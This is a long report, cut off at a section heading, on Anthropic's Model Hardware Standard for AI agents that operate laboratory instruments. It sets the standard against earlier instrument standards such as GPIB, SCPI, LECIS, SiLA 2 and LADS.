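# Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard and its first move into physical AI and autonomous science

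## What Anthropic released in August 2026 and how it works

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification for describing laboratory and factory equipment so that an AI agent can find a device, learn what it does and operate it within set limits. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, opened a research preview of the standard on 27 August 2026. It began the work with Janelia Research Campus, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's (HHMI) biomedical research centre in Virginia.

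In the Fortune magazine report *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, Forlini (2026) called the launch the company's first foray into physical AI, meaning AI that senses or acts on the physical world through machines such as robots and instruments. "First" needs qualifying because, as Anthropic notes, many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, to work with individual pieces of equipment. MHS is meant to put that work into a common form that other people and machines can reuse. The company says that connecting a laboratory's hardware usually takes weeks or months and that MHS cuts this to "hours or minutes". That figure is so far based on its partners' early projects.

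### Access and current status

A research preview is an early release to selected users. Laboratories and manufacturers apply through a waitlist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reported at launch that only a limited number of partners had access. Those partners include the biotechnology company Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University and the quantum computing company QuEra. Anthropic wants to build safety evaluations with them before it opens the standard to everyone.

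Anthropic has promised to make MHS open source after the preview and to publish guidance on safe use at the same time. That has not happened yet. On 20 November 2026 its announcement still put the open-source release in the future, and as of early December there is no sign of a public specification, licence or official code. The consultancy noze had looked for these two days after the launch. Its *Model Hardware Standard* lists as missing the text of the standard, its licence, a written security model and a conformance suite, which is a set of tests that show whether a driver follows the rules. The MHS projects then on the code-sharing site GitHub came from outsiders reacting to the news, one of whom said they were waiting for the real specification.

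Some working MHS code exists but is not public. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives preview participants an unreleased version of its robot software with MHS support. MBF Bioscience, which makes microscope software, is testing an MHS driver that is not yet available to customers.

Outsiders therefore know the design only from what Anthropic and its partners say about it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) class MHS with company previews and system cards. Such evidence can establish that a system exists and how its maker describes it, but it cannot replace independent replication. The same caution applies to Anthropic's description of MHS as "model-agnostic", which means that agents running on other companies' models can use it as well as Claude can. Nothing in the stated design contradicts this, but rival developers outside the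 preview have no specification to build against.

### Three machines on a bench

Suppose a biologist wants to know how much protein each of several dozen samples contains. On an automated bench, a machine called a liquid handler pipettes a small, measured volume of each sample into its own well on a plastic plate and adds a reagent that changes colour in the presence of protein. The plate may then need half an hour in an incubator, a temperature-controlled cabinet, while the colour develops. A robotic arm carries the plate to a plate reader, which measures light from each well. More protein gives a deeper colour, so the readings can be converted into concentrations.

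Each machine performs its own step easily, but the handovers between machines are difficult. The arm must not reach for the plate while the liquid handler is still dispensing, and the plate reader's drawer must be open when the arm arrives. Each machine usually comes with its own control software, which its maker did not design to exchange messages with the other machines.

Lab instruments can be badly mismatched. noze describes a bench at Carnegie Mellon University where the robotic arm was controlled by a scheduling program that watched a folder for new job files. The liquid handler accepted commands only through an old Windows scripting system, and the plate reader could be operated only by clicking buttons on a screen. The machines were spread across three computers. A specialist can connect such a set with custom code, but the code works only for that bench.

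*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, as saying that with MHS, "each device connects once through one interface." This appeals to people with complicated rigs because it reduces the number of connections they need. If every device had to exchange data directly with every other, *n* devices would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 custom links, or 3 links for 3 devices, 21 for 7 and 45 for 10. With a shared interface, *n* devices need only *n* connections.

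The formula slightly overstates the standard's benefit. With three devices there is no saving, and many laboratories already need only *n* links because they connect their devices through a central scheduling program. For those laboratories, the gain has to come from not having to write each connection from scratch and from having a description that comes with the device. Earlier instrument standards were also meant to provide the first of these benefits.

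### The driver and its two commands

A driver is software that translates between a computer and a particular device. A printer driver, for example, turns a word processor's general command to print into the signals that one make of printer responds to.

MHS standardises the general side of that exchange. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, an account of how AWS is adding MHS to its robot software, describes two primitive driver commands, "read" and "write". A read fetches a value from the device, such as its current temperature, and a write changes one, such as its target temperature. The driver still has to translate each command into whatever the machine accepts, such as a network message, a job file or a Windows script. Somebody has to write that translation once for each model of device.

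According to noze, MHS started from Bast's idea of a shared "state dictionary", a table in computer memory that lists each quantity in an experiment by name and current value. Any program attached to the rig can consult it. This history helps explain how two commands could be enough to control a robotic arm. If a device appears to programs as a list of named values, a program can move the arm by writing a new target position, and the driver gets the arm there. Anthropic has not said publicly how MHS treats actions that fit this picture less well, such as picking up a fresh pipette tip and checking that it is on. These may be writes to a value like "tip: attached", or the specification may add something more.

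The scheme does not depend on AI. Ordinary programs can issue reads and writes too, and Bast told Buntz that devices using MHS can exchange data directly with one another. AI agents use the same interface, but Anthropic has added several things for them that a conventional program would not need.

### Discovery, tags and the reference file

An agent has to know which devices are present before it can command them. In a custom integration, a programmer types in each device's address and commands. Anthropic says that an MHS driver makes its device discoverable in a standard format, so agents and devices can find each other over a network without a purpose-built translator.

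Existing AWS software gives an idea of what this involves. Strands Agents describes a network on which each robot broadcasts its presence and keeps sending a regular signal, so an agent that joins late still sees every machine and nobody has to maintain a central list. AWS is adding MHS as another option behind the same arrangement, but whether MHS itself uses such broadcasts is not public. Tetsuwan Scientific, one of the preview partners, lets a scientist write an instruction such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge. According to noze, Tetsuwan's software then searches the network for a suitable one and converts the speed into that machine's own settings.

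A list of commands still leaves out much of what an experienced technician knows. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which appears nowhere in the arm's code but matters when moving it near people or glassware. Such facts may be in paper manuals, a file on someone's computer, or the memory of a longtime user. MHS drivers contain tags, which are fields where the user can record these facts in ordinary language, either by typing them in or by answering an agent's questions about the hardware. Manufacturers can also supply the information. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

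The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent that has never used a particular model of centrifuge or camera reads the file first and relies on it to operate the device. According to noze, the main difference from older instrument standards is that this description is written for a language model and includes the physical constraints, while older descriptions only let two machines exchange messages.

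This file can hold only what somebody thought to write down, so Anthropic's claim that it gives the agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device" is too strong. Zhu and Cai point out that a common driver cannot work out accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. Anthropic's own announcement includes a counterexample from Genentech, where people had to explain to Claude that errors from foaming samples were a physical problem and not a software bug.

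The file also mixes advice with rules. The weight of the arm is advice, which helps only if the agent takes it into account. A maximum speed that the driver enforces is a rule, and it should hold whatever the agent decides. Anthropic has not explained how a limit that a user types in plain English becomes a check in the driver's code, which is the step where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

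For one product the division is on record. MBF Bioscience is writing an MHS driver for ScanImage, its program for running laser-scanning microscopes. Through the driver an agent can set the shape and timing of a scan, receive images as the microscope takes them and follow the state of the instrument, which helps to tell a slow run from a failing one. The rules come on top:

- The driver validates the whole configuration before it arms the microscope.
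- Only a deliberately short list of settings can change during a run.
- An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware and does not wait behind other commands.
- The interface does not operate at all until someone has properly commissioned ScanImage.

All four are software checks that an engineer at the company wrote for this instrument. A laboratory that writes its own driver for an old centrifuge will have to think of equivalent checks itself.

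### A small example

The example below uses an incubator, one of the devices in a launch diagram that accompanies GadgetBond's *Anthropic opens Model Hardware Standard preview* (2026). The example's layout, wording and numbers are invented and do not come from the MHS specification.

```
Device:       incubator, bench 2
Can measure:  chamber temperature (°C); door open or closed
Can change:   target temperature (°C)
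Limit:        target temperature between 30 and 40 °C
Notes:        Needs about 20 minutes to settle after the door opens.
```

A scientist asks an agent to keep a plate at 37 °C for half an hour. The agent searches the network, finds the incubator and loads this file. It reads the chamber temperature, which is 25 °C, and writes a target of 37 °C. The driver checks that the target is within the limit and sends the command to the incubator in the format it requires. The agent keeps reading the temperature. It instructs the arm to load the plate and, because of the note about settling, waits for the chamber to recover before starting the 30-minute count.

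If the agent garbles the number and writes 73, the driver rejects it and the samples survive. The design is meant to provide this protection without relying on the agent's judgement.

Other mistakes get past the temperature limit. If the technician who filled in the tags typed an upper limit of 400 instead of 40, the driver accepts 73. If the arm dropped the plate on the way, the incubator holds 37 °C with nothing inside, which a temperature limit can't detect but a camera might. The limit can also block legitimate work. Some procedures require a short period at 42 °C, and the driver will block that request until a person changes the file. Strands Agents says that agents stay within a device's bounds "by default", which leaves open who may lift a bound and how.

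Zhu and Cai list features that an interface of this kind needs once its commands reach physical equipment, including units, calibration records and some indication of how recent and how certain each sensor value is. A reading of "37" from the incubator could be correct and still mislead an agent that doesn't know whether the figure is in Celsius, whether it is seconds or an hour old, and whether anyone has checked the sensor this year. They also ask for a dry-run mode, an emergency stop that does not depend on the model, and a permanent log that links each low-level command to the instruction behind it. Of these features, the invented file above includes only the units. Anthropic has not yet published the real standard, so it is unclear how many of the others it requires.

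### Three ways to send a command

An agent needs some channel through which its reads and writes reach the driver, and Anthropic lists three.

One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI models to software tools and data. A program called an MCP server presents a set of tools, each with a description, and the model picks one and supplies the inputs. A year after its release, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, which also announced the transfer of the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Many agents can therefore already use this route.

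The command line is a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. Coding agents are good at using it, and a single command can read a sensor or set a value.

The remaining route is a code file, a program that calls the driver directly. It matters most in practice because a language model is slow compared with machinery. Several seconds may pass each time an agent looks at a result, reasons about it and issues the next command. That delay is fine for an incubator, but too long for a laser that drifts in a fraction of a second and wasteful for a job that repeats the same forty steps all night. The agent can instead write a program that chains together driver commands for one or more devices, start it, and let the machines run without a decision from the model at every step.

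In Anthropic's laser example, Claude moved one of the controls, looked through a camera to see where the beam had gone, and tried again, gradually learning what each adjustment did. It then wrote what it had learned into a deterministic script, a fixed program that follows the same rules on every run without an AI model making decisions. After that, a single command aligned the laser.

noze finds the same pattern in the partners' projects generally: the agent's job is to produce a script and then get out of the way. This has real advantages. People can read a script before they trust it, keep old versions and test it hundreds of times, none of which is possible with a chain of reasoning that may come out differently tomorrow. The price is that a script notices only what its author planned for. An agent that watches each step might stop when a plate arrives cracked, while a script with no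 check for cracks carries on. The driver's limits should still apply in either case, since the script acts on the devices through driver commands.

### Whether MHS is built on MCP

News reports disagree about how MHS relates to MCP. Anthropic describes MCP as one of the three control routes and says agents can reach MHS through standard protocols such as MCP. Buntz likewise reports that MHS "is not limited to MCP". Forlini, however, writes that MHS is "built on" MCP, which would make MHS an extension of MCP for hardware.

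This report follows Anthropic's account because the company wrote the standard and the other details fit. In the code that Strands Agents shows for the unreleased AWS version, a developer switches a robot to MHS by changing one setting, and MCP does not appear. The confusion is still understandable. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic's technical staff compared MCP to USB in an interview with Forlini, and TNW quotes Kemeny as saying that MHS will do for hardware what MCP did for software. That statement compares the goals of the two standards, but it is easy to mistake for a description of how MHS works.

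Digital Matters' *Model Hardware Standard* (2026) argues that the difference matters in practice, because a company that already has MCP servers still lacks the driver underneath, while a laboratory that has never used MCP can use MHS from the command line or from code. MHS seems to contain both a driver and a protocol, although *Model Hardware Standard* calls it only a driver, on the ground that a protocol governs how two parties communicate while a driver defines one piece of equipment. MHS also includes a standard format in which devices and agents find each other across a network, which is effectively a protocol, and AWS includes MHS in its software alongside two other means of carrying messages between robots.

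Instruments can also be connected through MCP without the extra layer that MHS adds. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) presents instrMCP, a framework that links coding agents to scientific instruments through MCP and a shared electronic notebook. Its safeguards are in the connecting software. When the agent tries to change an instrument's settings, the scientist has to approve the change in a dialog box. The framework also sorts tools into safe, unsafe and dangerous tiers, and a separate scanner blocks code that tries to run arbitrary commands or reach files outside its area.

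This protects the instrument as long as every command passes through instrMCP. A colleague's script that controls the instrument another way bypasses these checks. MHS puts its limits in the driver, so they should apply whether a command comes through MCP, the command line or a script. The two approaches could work together, with a person approving unusual requests and the driver refusing any that exceed its limits.

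### Machines that MHS cannot reach

MHS works only with devices that have a programmable interface, which lets other software control them. An agent can't use it to run an incubator that has only a dial and a display, or much of the older equipment in ordinary laboratories. Kemeny told Forlini that not all existing equipment can connect as it is, and that Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add MHS to current products and to build new ones that support it from the start.

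A laboratory with enough patience can probably connect many devices that Anthropic's rule would exclude. The Carnegie Mellon plate reader had only on-screen buttons, yet noze counts it among the instruments for which the team got a driver working. The driver presumably operates the screen in a person's place, a common workaround that tends to break when the manufacturer moves a button in a software update. A laboratory that does this depends on a connection that the manufacturer never agreed to support.

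## Why earlier standards did not make laboratory instruments work together

Engineers have worked on common interfaces for instruments since the 1960s because, like MHS, these reduce the software needed to connect devices. With a common interface, ten devices need ten drivers instead of up to 45 pairwise translators. The maximum number of translators grows quadratically, so doubling the laboratory to 20 devices raises it to 190. *R&D lab automation at scale*, an article by the optics company ZEISS, incorrectly describes the growth in complexity without standards as exponential.

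The saving is larger across a whole market. If laboratories use 200 models of instrument and 15 control programs, and every program has to work with every instrument, somebody must write 3,000 drivers. With one shared interface, instrument makers write 200 drivers and software companies add support for the interface to 15 programs. But everyone has to choose the same interface. If there are two, makers must support both or somebody must write a bridge between them. The first maker to adopt either one also gains little until software companies support it.

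A "shared interface" may also cover only part of what two devices need to work together. They may have the same plug but format their messages differently. They may share a format but use different commands for the same job, or share the commands but return data with different meanings. Most instrument standards solved only one or two of these problems.

### GPIB and SCPI

Hewlett-Packard designed a connection for its own electronic instruments in the late 1960s so that one computer could control a bench of voltmeters and signal generators. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, adopted the design in 1975 as standard IEEE 488, and engineers came to call it the General Purpose Interface Bus, or GPIB. It specified the connector, the electrical signals and how up to 15 devices take turns on the wire. Competing makers adopted it too, and for decades serious bench instruments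 normally had a GPIB socket.

GPIB did not define the content of messages. Two voltmeters with the same socket could need different text commands for the same measurement, so a laboratory that changed suppliers could keep its cables but had to rewrite its programs. A 1987 extension, IEEE 488.2, standardized the message format and required every instrument to accept a few common commands, such as `*IDN?`, which returns the instrument's maker, model and serial number.

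In 1990 a group of manufacturers added Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments (SCPI), which gives measurements shared names. For example, `MEASure:VOLTage:DC?` reads a direct-current voltage from any voltmeter that supports it. Because SCPI commands are plain text, they work over USB or Ethernet as well as GPIB, and makers of oscilloscopes, power supplies and meters still support them.

SCPI shows that competing makers can agree on what commands mean, but agreement was easier for electronic instruments because they measure a fairly short list of quantities, in units everybody already shared, and do not pass objects to one another. Even so, SCPI does not make instruments interchangeable. Makers add their own commands for special functions, and a program for one oscilloscope often needs changes before it works with another.

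### LECIS and the device capability dataset

In a biology or chemistry laboratory, instruments also have to pass samples to one another. During the 1990s, a consortium at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on common commands for such equipment, and in 1998 the standards body ASTM approved the result as the Laboratory Equipment Control Interface Specification (LECIS). *New Standards and Approaches for Integrating Instruments into Laboratory Automation Systems* (Staab and Kramer, 2001) described the aim as making laboratory equipment as easy to connect as a printer.

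LECIS standardised how instruments behaved. After power-up, an instrument waited for the command INIT, initialised itself and reported that it was idle. The command SETUP then took it through configuration to normal operation. Other standard messages paused it, aborted a task or locked its sample door. After an emergency stop, a person had to restart the instrument at the bench. Every instrument had to support all the standard messages and pass straight through any state that did not apply to it, so a controller could treat a balance and a complex analyser in the same way.

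Earlier standards largely left out the functions specific to each type of instrument. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Laboratory Equipment Control Interface (LECIS)* defines the interactions that all equipment needs and leaves the specialised ones to the manufacturer. A controller therefore had a standard way to tell a centrifuge to start processing, but it needed a separate data file to find out which settings that centrifuge accepted.

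NIST was also designing that file, which it called the device capability dataset. Staab and Kramer distinguish prescriptive standards, which make all devices behave alike, from descriptive ones, which give people a common way to record how devices differ. They thought laboratories needed both, because making every device behave the same was neither possible nor desirable. The dataset would list a device's size, location, ports, commands, errors and maintenance needs. The manufacturer would supply the fixed facts, the people who set up the system and its methods would add theirs, and the running system would update quantities such as the remaining reagent. A companion dataset would hold information about the whole bench that doesn't belong to any single device, including the paths a robot may take without hitting anything.

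This closely resembles the reference file in MHS, which came 25 years later. But a conventional program was going to read the earlier one, so every field needed an exact place and type. Staab and Kramer reported that three data languages were competing and that there was no consensus on the format.

LECIS was never widely adopted. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had helped write it, used it on a plate-handling machine of its own. Staab and Kramer list four companies that planned to use or support it, two of them drug companies and two working on automation software. In 2003 OMG, a software-standards consortium, published its own version, *Laboratory Equipment Control Interface*, and complained in it that vendors "have not been able to agree upon a common control standard". ASTM renewed LECIS in 2004 but withdrew it in 2009 without a replacement, saying that it "has become obsolete to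 the industry and is not being used".

Hospital laboratories had a narrower need, to get results from an analyser into a computer. NCCLS's *Standard Specification for Low-Level Protocol to Transfer Messages Between Clinical Laboratory Instruments* covers how digital information travels between the two machines, which is much easier to agree on than how to operate them.

### SiLA and SiLA 2

A non-profit consortium called Standardization in Lab Automation (SiLA) made the next serious attempt. It wants to make everyday connections possible, such as linking a plate reader to a liquid handler or a balance to the laboratory's database. Its original device-control specification defined a standard interface through which software could communicate with any laboratory device. Fraunhofer IPA's *Device Drivers* describes a code library that the German research institute wrote to make drivers cheaper,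 including drivers that cover whole families of devices.

SiLA 2, which dates from 2018, instead standardised how a device presents its capabilities. Each capability is a "feature", made up of commands that the device carries out and properties that it reports. *SiLA 2 hands on* (2019) gives the example of an automated freezer whose "Get tube" command takes a list of tube IDs and returns each tube's position on the output rack. A program can broadcast a message to find every SiLA 2 device on the network, then request a list of features from each one.

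SiLA 2's description of an instrument is precise enough for software to act on. UniteLabs, which sells instrument connectors and helps maintain SiLA 2, explains that a typed schema specifies the inputs a command expects, the kind of value a property returns, and the units and limits. A control program can therefore reject a malformed command before sending it, according to the company's *End Times Are Nigh for the 'Fragmentation Tax'* (2026). SiLA 2 already had discovery, self-description and checks on values several years before Anthropic announced MHS.

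SiLA 2 leaves much of the vocabulary to each maker. The consortium has standardised some features so that suppliers can share commands, but a maker can also write its own. One freezer might offer "Get tube" with a list of IDs, while another offers "Retrieve" with rack coordinates. A program can read both descriptions correctly but cannot tell that the commands do the same job unless a programmer has specified this.

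Support for the standard also varies between implementations. UniteLabs relies heavily on an option that lets the instrument open the connection to the control software, because this avoids long negotiations with a company's IT department over network access. PyPI's *Python implementation of the SiLA 2 standard for lab automation* supports only connections that the control software opens. "SiLA 2 compatible" products may therefore not support both kinds of connection.

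Nobody seems to have published a count of SiLA 2 instruments in use, and the available indicators are weak. SLAS, the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening, scores the standard 5 for activity, 4 for adoption and 3 for vendor support, but doesn't say how many people gave the ratings. noze found that developers had updated two of the main SiLA 2 code libraries in August 2026, though each had only ten to twenty stars on its hosting site. noze reasonably discounts the star count, since few people outside instrument companies would have reason to follow such projects.

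The closest thing to an independent test of SiLA 2 is a master's thesis at the drug company Roche, a buyer rather than a supplier of the instruments. Berger, in *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, surveyed instrument makers at a 2024 trade fair and found growing support for the standard. Berger then used it to connect a balance, a pH meter and a robotic arm for preparing buffer solutions. All three worked, although older instruments caused difficulties, and Berger recommended SiLA 2 as the main standard for a Roche laboratory building due to open in 2029. The pilot was small, and the summary gives no survey percentages.

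### LADS

Factories had meanwhile widely adopted OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) extends it to laboratory instruments. The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, developed LADS with two German industry associations, Spectaris and VDMA.

LADS standardises more of a device's structure than SiLA 2 does. OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* describes two views of each device. The hardware view of a centrifuge lists the lid, rotor, drive and compressor, with maintenance records for each part and the calibration status of the whole. The functional view uses standard elements, such as sensors, timers and controllers, to represent what a control program needs to operate the machine. LADS also defines how a run proceeds. The control program uploads a method, starts it, follows the current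 step and the estimated time remaining, and receives results linked to the sample and to whoever started the run.

LADS does not yet cover samples, consumables or links to shared scientific dictionaries, which OPC Foundation's *LADS Base System* lists as possible subjects for a future part. In Spectaris' *Robotics and Automation in the Laboratory* (2026), LADS technical lead Matthias Arnold adds that drawers, racks and access points are outside LADS itself. A robotic arm needs information about these to put a plate into a plate reader. Developers can get it by combining LADS with another OPC UA specification for spatial positions, but the 2023 demonstrations Arnold cites were animations of a virtual laboratory.

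LADS is also newer to the market. Berger found no commercial LADS products and had to build a basic OPC UA server for the pilot, because the reference code existed only in C++ and C#. By March 2026 Spectaris was advertising a trade-fair exhibit that would connect products from 18 manufacturers through open standards, including LADS. ZEISS, which takes part in SiLA at board level, recommends SiLA 2 for research laboratories whose procedures change often and LADS for laboratories close to manufacturing. The division is sensible, but an instrument maker with both kinds of customer has to support two standards.

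Spectaris also surveyed its member manufacturers about their typical customers. Only 5% described those laboratories as largely automated, with networked systems. The percentages fit a sample of about 20 companies, so the 5% was probably one company and is only a rough sign that networked laboratories are rare.

### Open-source control software

Many scientists built their own control systems rather than wait for the manufacturers. Large physics facilities usually use EPICS, which Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories began developing in the late 1980s and which now controls particle accelerators, telescopes and X-ray sources. EPICS represents a machine as a set of named values that any authorised program on the network can read or write. A value can carry its unit, the time of the reading, an alarm state and limits on what a program may write to it. This way of controlling a machine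 is very close to the "read" and "write" commands of MHS.

EPICS standardises the form of these values, but each facility chooses the names and how to organise them. Bluesky, a set of Python tools from Brookhaven National Laboratory, adds a layer above EPICS for describing experiments and recording data consistently. Both have lasted partly because large facilities employ permanent teams of control engineers, whereas a biology group may have only one postdoctoral researcher who can program.

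Micro-Manager and PyLabRobot each cover a single field in depth. Micro-Manager, which began at the University of California, San Francisco, in 2005, gives cameras, stages and shutters from many makers common commands, so one program can operate very different microscopes. PyLabRobot, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does the same for liquid handlers. A scientist writes "aspirate" and "dispense" in Python, and the library translates the commands for a Hamilton, Tecan or Opentrons machine. Because each covers only equipment that does similar things, its commands have settled meanings, which was hard to achieve in the general standards. But somebody has to write support for each new model and repair it when a maker changes the device's internal software.

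Other groups write a complete system for their own kind of experiment. *An Intranet of Things approach for adaptable control*, by Bowler, Zakka and colleagues, presents behaviorMate, which controls rewards, sounds and displays while a mouse runs on a treadmill or through a virtual maze. The group built it because proprietary systems are expensive for each rig and other open systems require programming. With behaviorMate, a treadmill rig costs about $1,700 and a virtual-reality rig about $3,700, and users can set up most experiments without writing code. It works well for these experiments, but it adds another message format, which any new component on the network may have to follow.

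Agreement can be hard even within one organisation. The Allen Institute's *Data Acquisition* advises scientists to keep an instrument's software separate from the laboratory's wider systems and to connect them with a thin adapter. The institute has common tools for moving data and keeping records, but it acknowledges that some older projects do not follow the design and that not every platform uses the tools.

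### Which explanations hold up

People in the field usually give four reasons for this record: manufacturers profit from closed software, old instruments stay in service, format is easier to standardize than meaning, and laboratories have different needs. Makers of electronic instruments also competed with one another, and their customers also kept old equipment, yet SCPI spread among those instruments while LECIS did not spread among laboratory instruments.

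#### Commercial interest

A maker whose instruments work only with its own software can charge for connections and make switching expensive. In July 2026 UniteLabs reported that automation leads at Roche, Bayer, Takeda, BioNTech, Lonza, Novo Nordisk and the Botnar Institute had signed a letter of intent to require open connectivity in all new hardware purchases, with 2027 as the target. They object to a "fragmentation tax", the cost of integration work that recurs with every new device, software update or change of supplier. UniteLabs sells a remedy and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the signatories pay for the integration work.

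Some customers also benefit from a closed system. R&D World, in a comparison of automation suppliers, notes that buying from a single vendor reduces the work of qualifying equipment in a regulated laboratory, where the owner must document that the whole system performs as intended. ZEISS favours standards but rates the initial effort of a standards-based integration as comparable to that of a proprietary one. Standards save work later, when the laboratory changes its procedures or adds devices, so a buyer with one fixed procedure may never benefit. ZEISS says that such a laboratory can treat standardisation as optional for now.

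Commercial interest slows the adoption of standards but does not prevent it. Makers of electronic instruments had the same incentive and adopted SCPI anyway. Berger's interviews suggest that user demand strongly influences whether a manufacturer adopts a standard. The history of LECIS is consistent with this, since national laboratories and a few companies supported it but buyers in general never made it a condition of purchase. The drug companies' letter directly tests this explanation, though it will matter much more once a company has rejected an otherwise suitable instrument because of its interface.

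#### Old equipment

Jenca Schmitt, chief technology officer of the instrument company Velaris, told Spectaris that older devices with closed interfaces and proprietary data formats leave laboratories with "data islands". Drug Discovery News' *Orchestration over automation at SLAS 2026* quotes a similar industry view that laboratories are "not going to rip everything out and start again". If instruments last 15 years and a laboratory replaces them at a steady rate, a rule for new purchases would cover only a third of them after five years.

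The age of laboratory instruments explains why standards were adopted slowly better than it explains why they failed. ASTM withdrew LECIS after eleven years, in which time many laboratories could have bought new instruments that supported it. Berger added SiLA 2 to existing instruments, with some trouble, because they already accepted commands from a computer. An instrument's age matters less than whether its maker provided and documented a way to control it from a computer.

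#### Form and meaning

The standards themselves give good evidence for the third explanation, because one can see where each of them stops.

| Standard | What it fixes for every device | What it leaves to makers or users |
|---|---|---|
| GPIB | Plug, signals, turn-taking | All commands |
| SCPI | Message format; names of common measurements | Special functions |
| LECIS | Starting, pausing, stopping, handing over samples | What the instrument does in between |
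| SiLA 2 | How a device describes its features | Most of the features |
| LADS | Device structure, states, runs and results | Shared scientific terms; samples; positions, unless another specification adds them |

SCPI could standardize what its commands meant because units such as the volt already had agreed definitions. "Mix gently" has no agreed definition, and its meaning depends on the liquid, the tube and the machine. Laboperator, whose company sells software built on both SiLA and LADS, concedes that standards provide "structure—not full semantic meaning" and that laboratories still need experts to define the rest. Micro-Manager and PyLabRobot also suggest that meaning is hard to standardize across varied equipment, since they settled it once they had narrowed the range of equipment.

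#### Different needs

Differences between laboratories explain behaviorMate and the patchwork at the Allen Institute. They are a less convincing explanation for the pharmaceutical industry, where many companies run similar tests on similar liquid handlers and plate readers but still pay for custom connections. There, the lack of a shared vocabulary and of firm demands from buyers probably matters more than differences in need.

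The comparison with SCPI suggests that the main causes were a lack of shared meaning and buyers' weak purchasing power, with old equipment slowing progress throughout. Because the comparison relies on one clear success in a neighbouring field, it cannot establish how much each cause contributed.

### What MHS changes

Most parts of the MHS design have precedents in SiLA 2, EPICS or the device capability dataset, but having a language model read the description is new. A conventional program can use a fact only if its programmer anticipated it and gave it a field. People had to agree on every field in NIST's dataset before anyone could rely on it. A language model can use a sentence such as "this arm drifts to the left when cold", which no committee would have thought to include. It can also read "Get tube" on one freezer and "Retrieve" on another and infer that both fetch a sample.

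MHS may therefore need much less agreement than earlier standards did, but it is also less predictable. Software that reads a typed SiLA 2 description gets the same result every time, and SiLA has a test suite that checks whether different implementations work together. A model could interpret an ambiguous note differently on different days, and the driver's limits would catch only some of the resulting mistakes.

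The other change is that an agent helps write the driver, which should reduce the work of connecting an instrument for the first time. Berger tried this for SiLA 2 with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drafted the feature definitions for a balance from its command list and the SiLA 2 specification. The results were promising, but the method needed human supervision and better documentation. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the MHS partners report writing drivers in hours.

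Making drivers easier to write would help the older standards just as much. UniteLabs and SiLA are preparing their own AI tool to generate SiLA 2 features. Easier coding also weakens the case for having one standard, because 45 translators are far less daunting when an agent can write each of them in an afternoon. But somebody still has to test them, and test them again after a maker updates an instrument. Ten drivers need much less of this repeated testing than 45 translators.

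### Bridges from the older standards to AI agents

An agent can reach a SiLA 2 or OPC UA device without MHS. *Interoperable Natural Language Interfaces for Self-Driving Labs via Model Context Protocol* presents an architecture that connects MCP to software for coordinating self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, a program chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. The architecture lets scientists operate the laboratory in ordinary language. *SiLA MCP Server*, a page in Glama's directory of MCP software, lists a small third-party program that lets Claude query SiLA devices and send them commands, but Glama has no ready-to-run version. For industrial equipment, Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces a commercial product with an MCP interface to OPC UA data.

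The OPC Foundation (2026) said in April 2026 that it would convert more than 430 of its industry specifications into formats that AI systems can search and use through MCP. This mainly helps an AI assistant find and apply the right specification when an engineer is building a system. Operating a device still requires a working OPC UA server on that device. Holger Kenn, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that AI agents in industry need "correctness and reliability as good or better than existing engineering approaches", and that grounding them in OPC UA's established meanings would help.

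Kenn spoke four months before the MHS launch, and neither SiLA nor the group behind LADS appears to have responded publicly to MHS. In a July article, also before the launch, UniteLabs argued that a connected laboratory should run on open standards and expressed distrust of "open" platforms from companies that sell robots. Anthropic doesn't sell robots, but it sells the AI model that many laboratories would use with MHS, so a maintainer of SiLA 2 might well have the same doubts about Anthropic.

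MHS could also work with the older standards. A developer could write one MHS driver that translates any SiLA 2 feature into reads and writes, which would let an MHS agent use every SiLA 2 instrument. SiLA 2 already supplies the units, limits and command names, and the tags in MHS could hold the informal knowledge that SiLA 2 has no field for. Anthropic has not announced such a driver. Without one, a manufacturer that already supports SiLA 2 and LADS has a third interface to maintain.

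### What still depends on manufacturers

Anthropic told Fortune that it wants to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists. MHS can reduce a laboratory's dependence on one maker's control software, but only if the device has some interface that other software can use. For closed devices, Anthropic has to ask manufacturers to cooperate, as the groups behind LECIS, SiLA and LADS did. A better description format gives a reluctant maker no new reason to agree, but demand from customers who want to use AI agents might.

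The drug companies' letter may have more influence than any specification. UniteLabs expects it to lead manufacturers to build SiLA 2 and LADS support into new instruments, document their interfaces publicly and end recurring connection fees. An instrument that met those terms would also be easy to connect to MHS. A closed instrument bought in 2020 will not work with any of the three standards unless its maker opens its interface or somebody writes software to press its on-screen buttons.

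## What the first laboratories to use it reported

QuEra, Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University, Janelia, the University of Washington and Tetsuwan Scientific had already used MHS when Anthropic opened the preview. Their accounts are the main evidence on whether MHS shortens the integration work that earlier standards left to specialists. They are case reports, which can show that something is possible, and sometimes how well it worked, but rarely show why without a comparison.

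QuEra published a technical article and its own press release. The partners also wrote accounts for Anthropic's launch, and noze summarised their figures.

### Why a laser loses its lock

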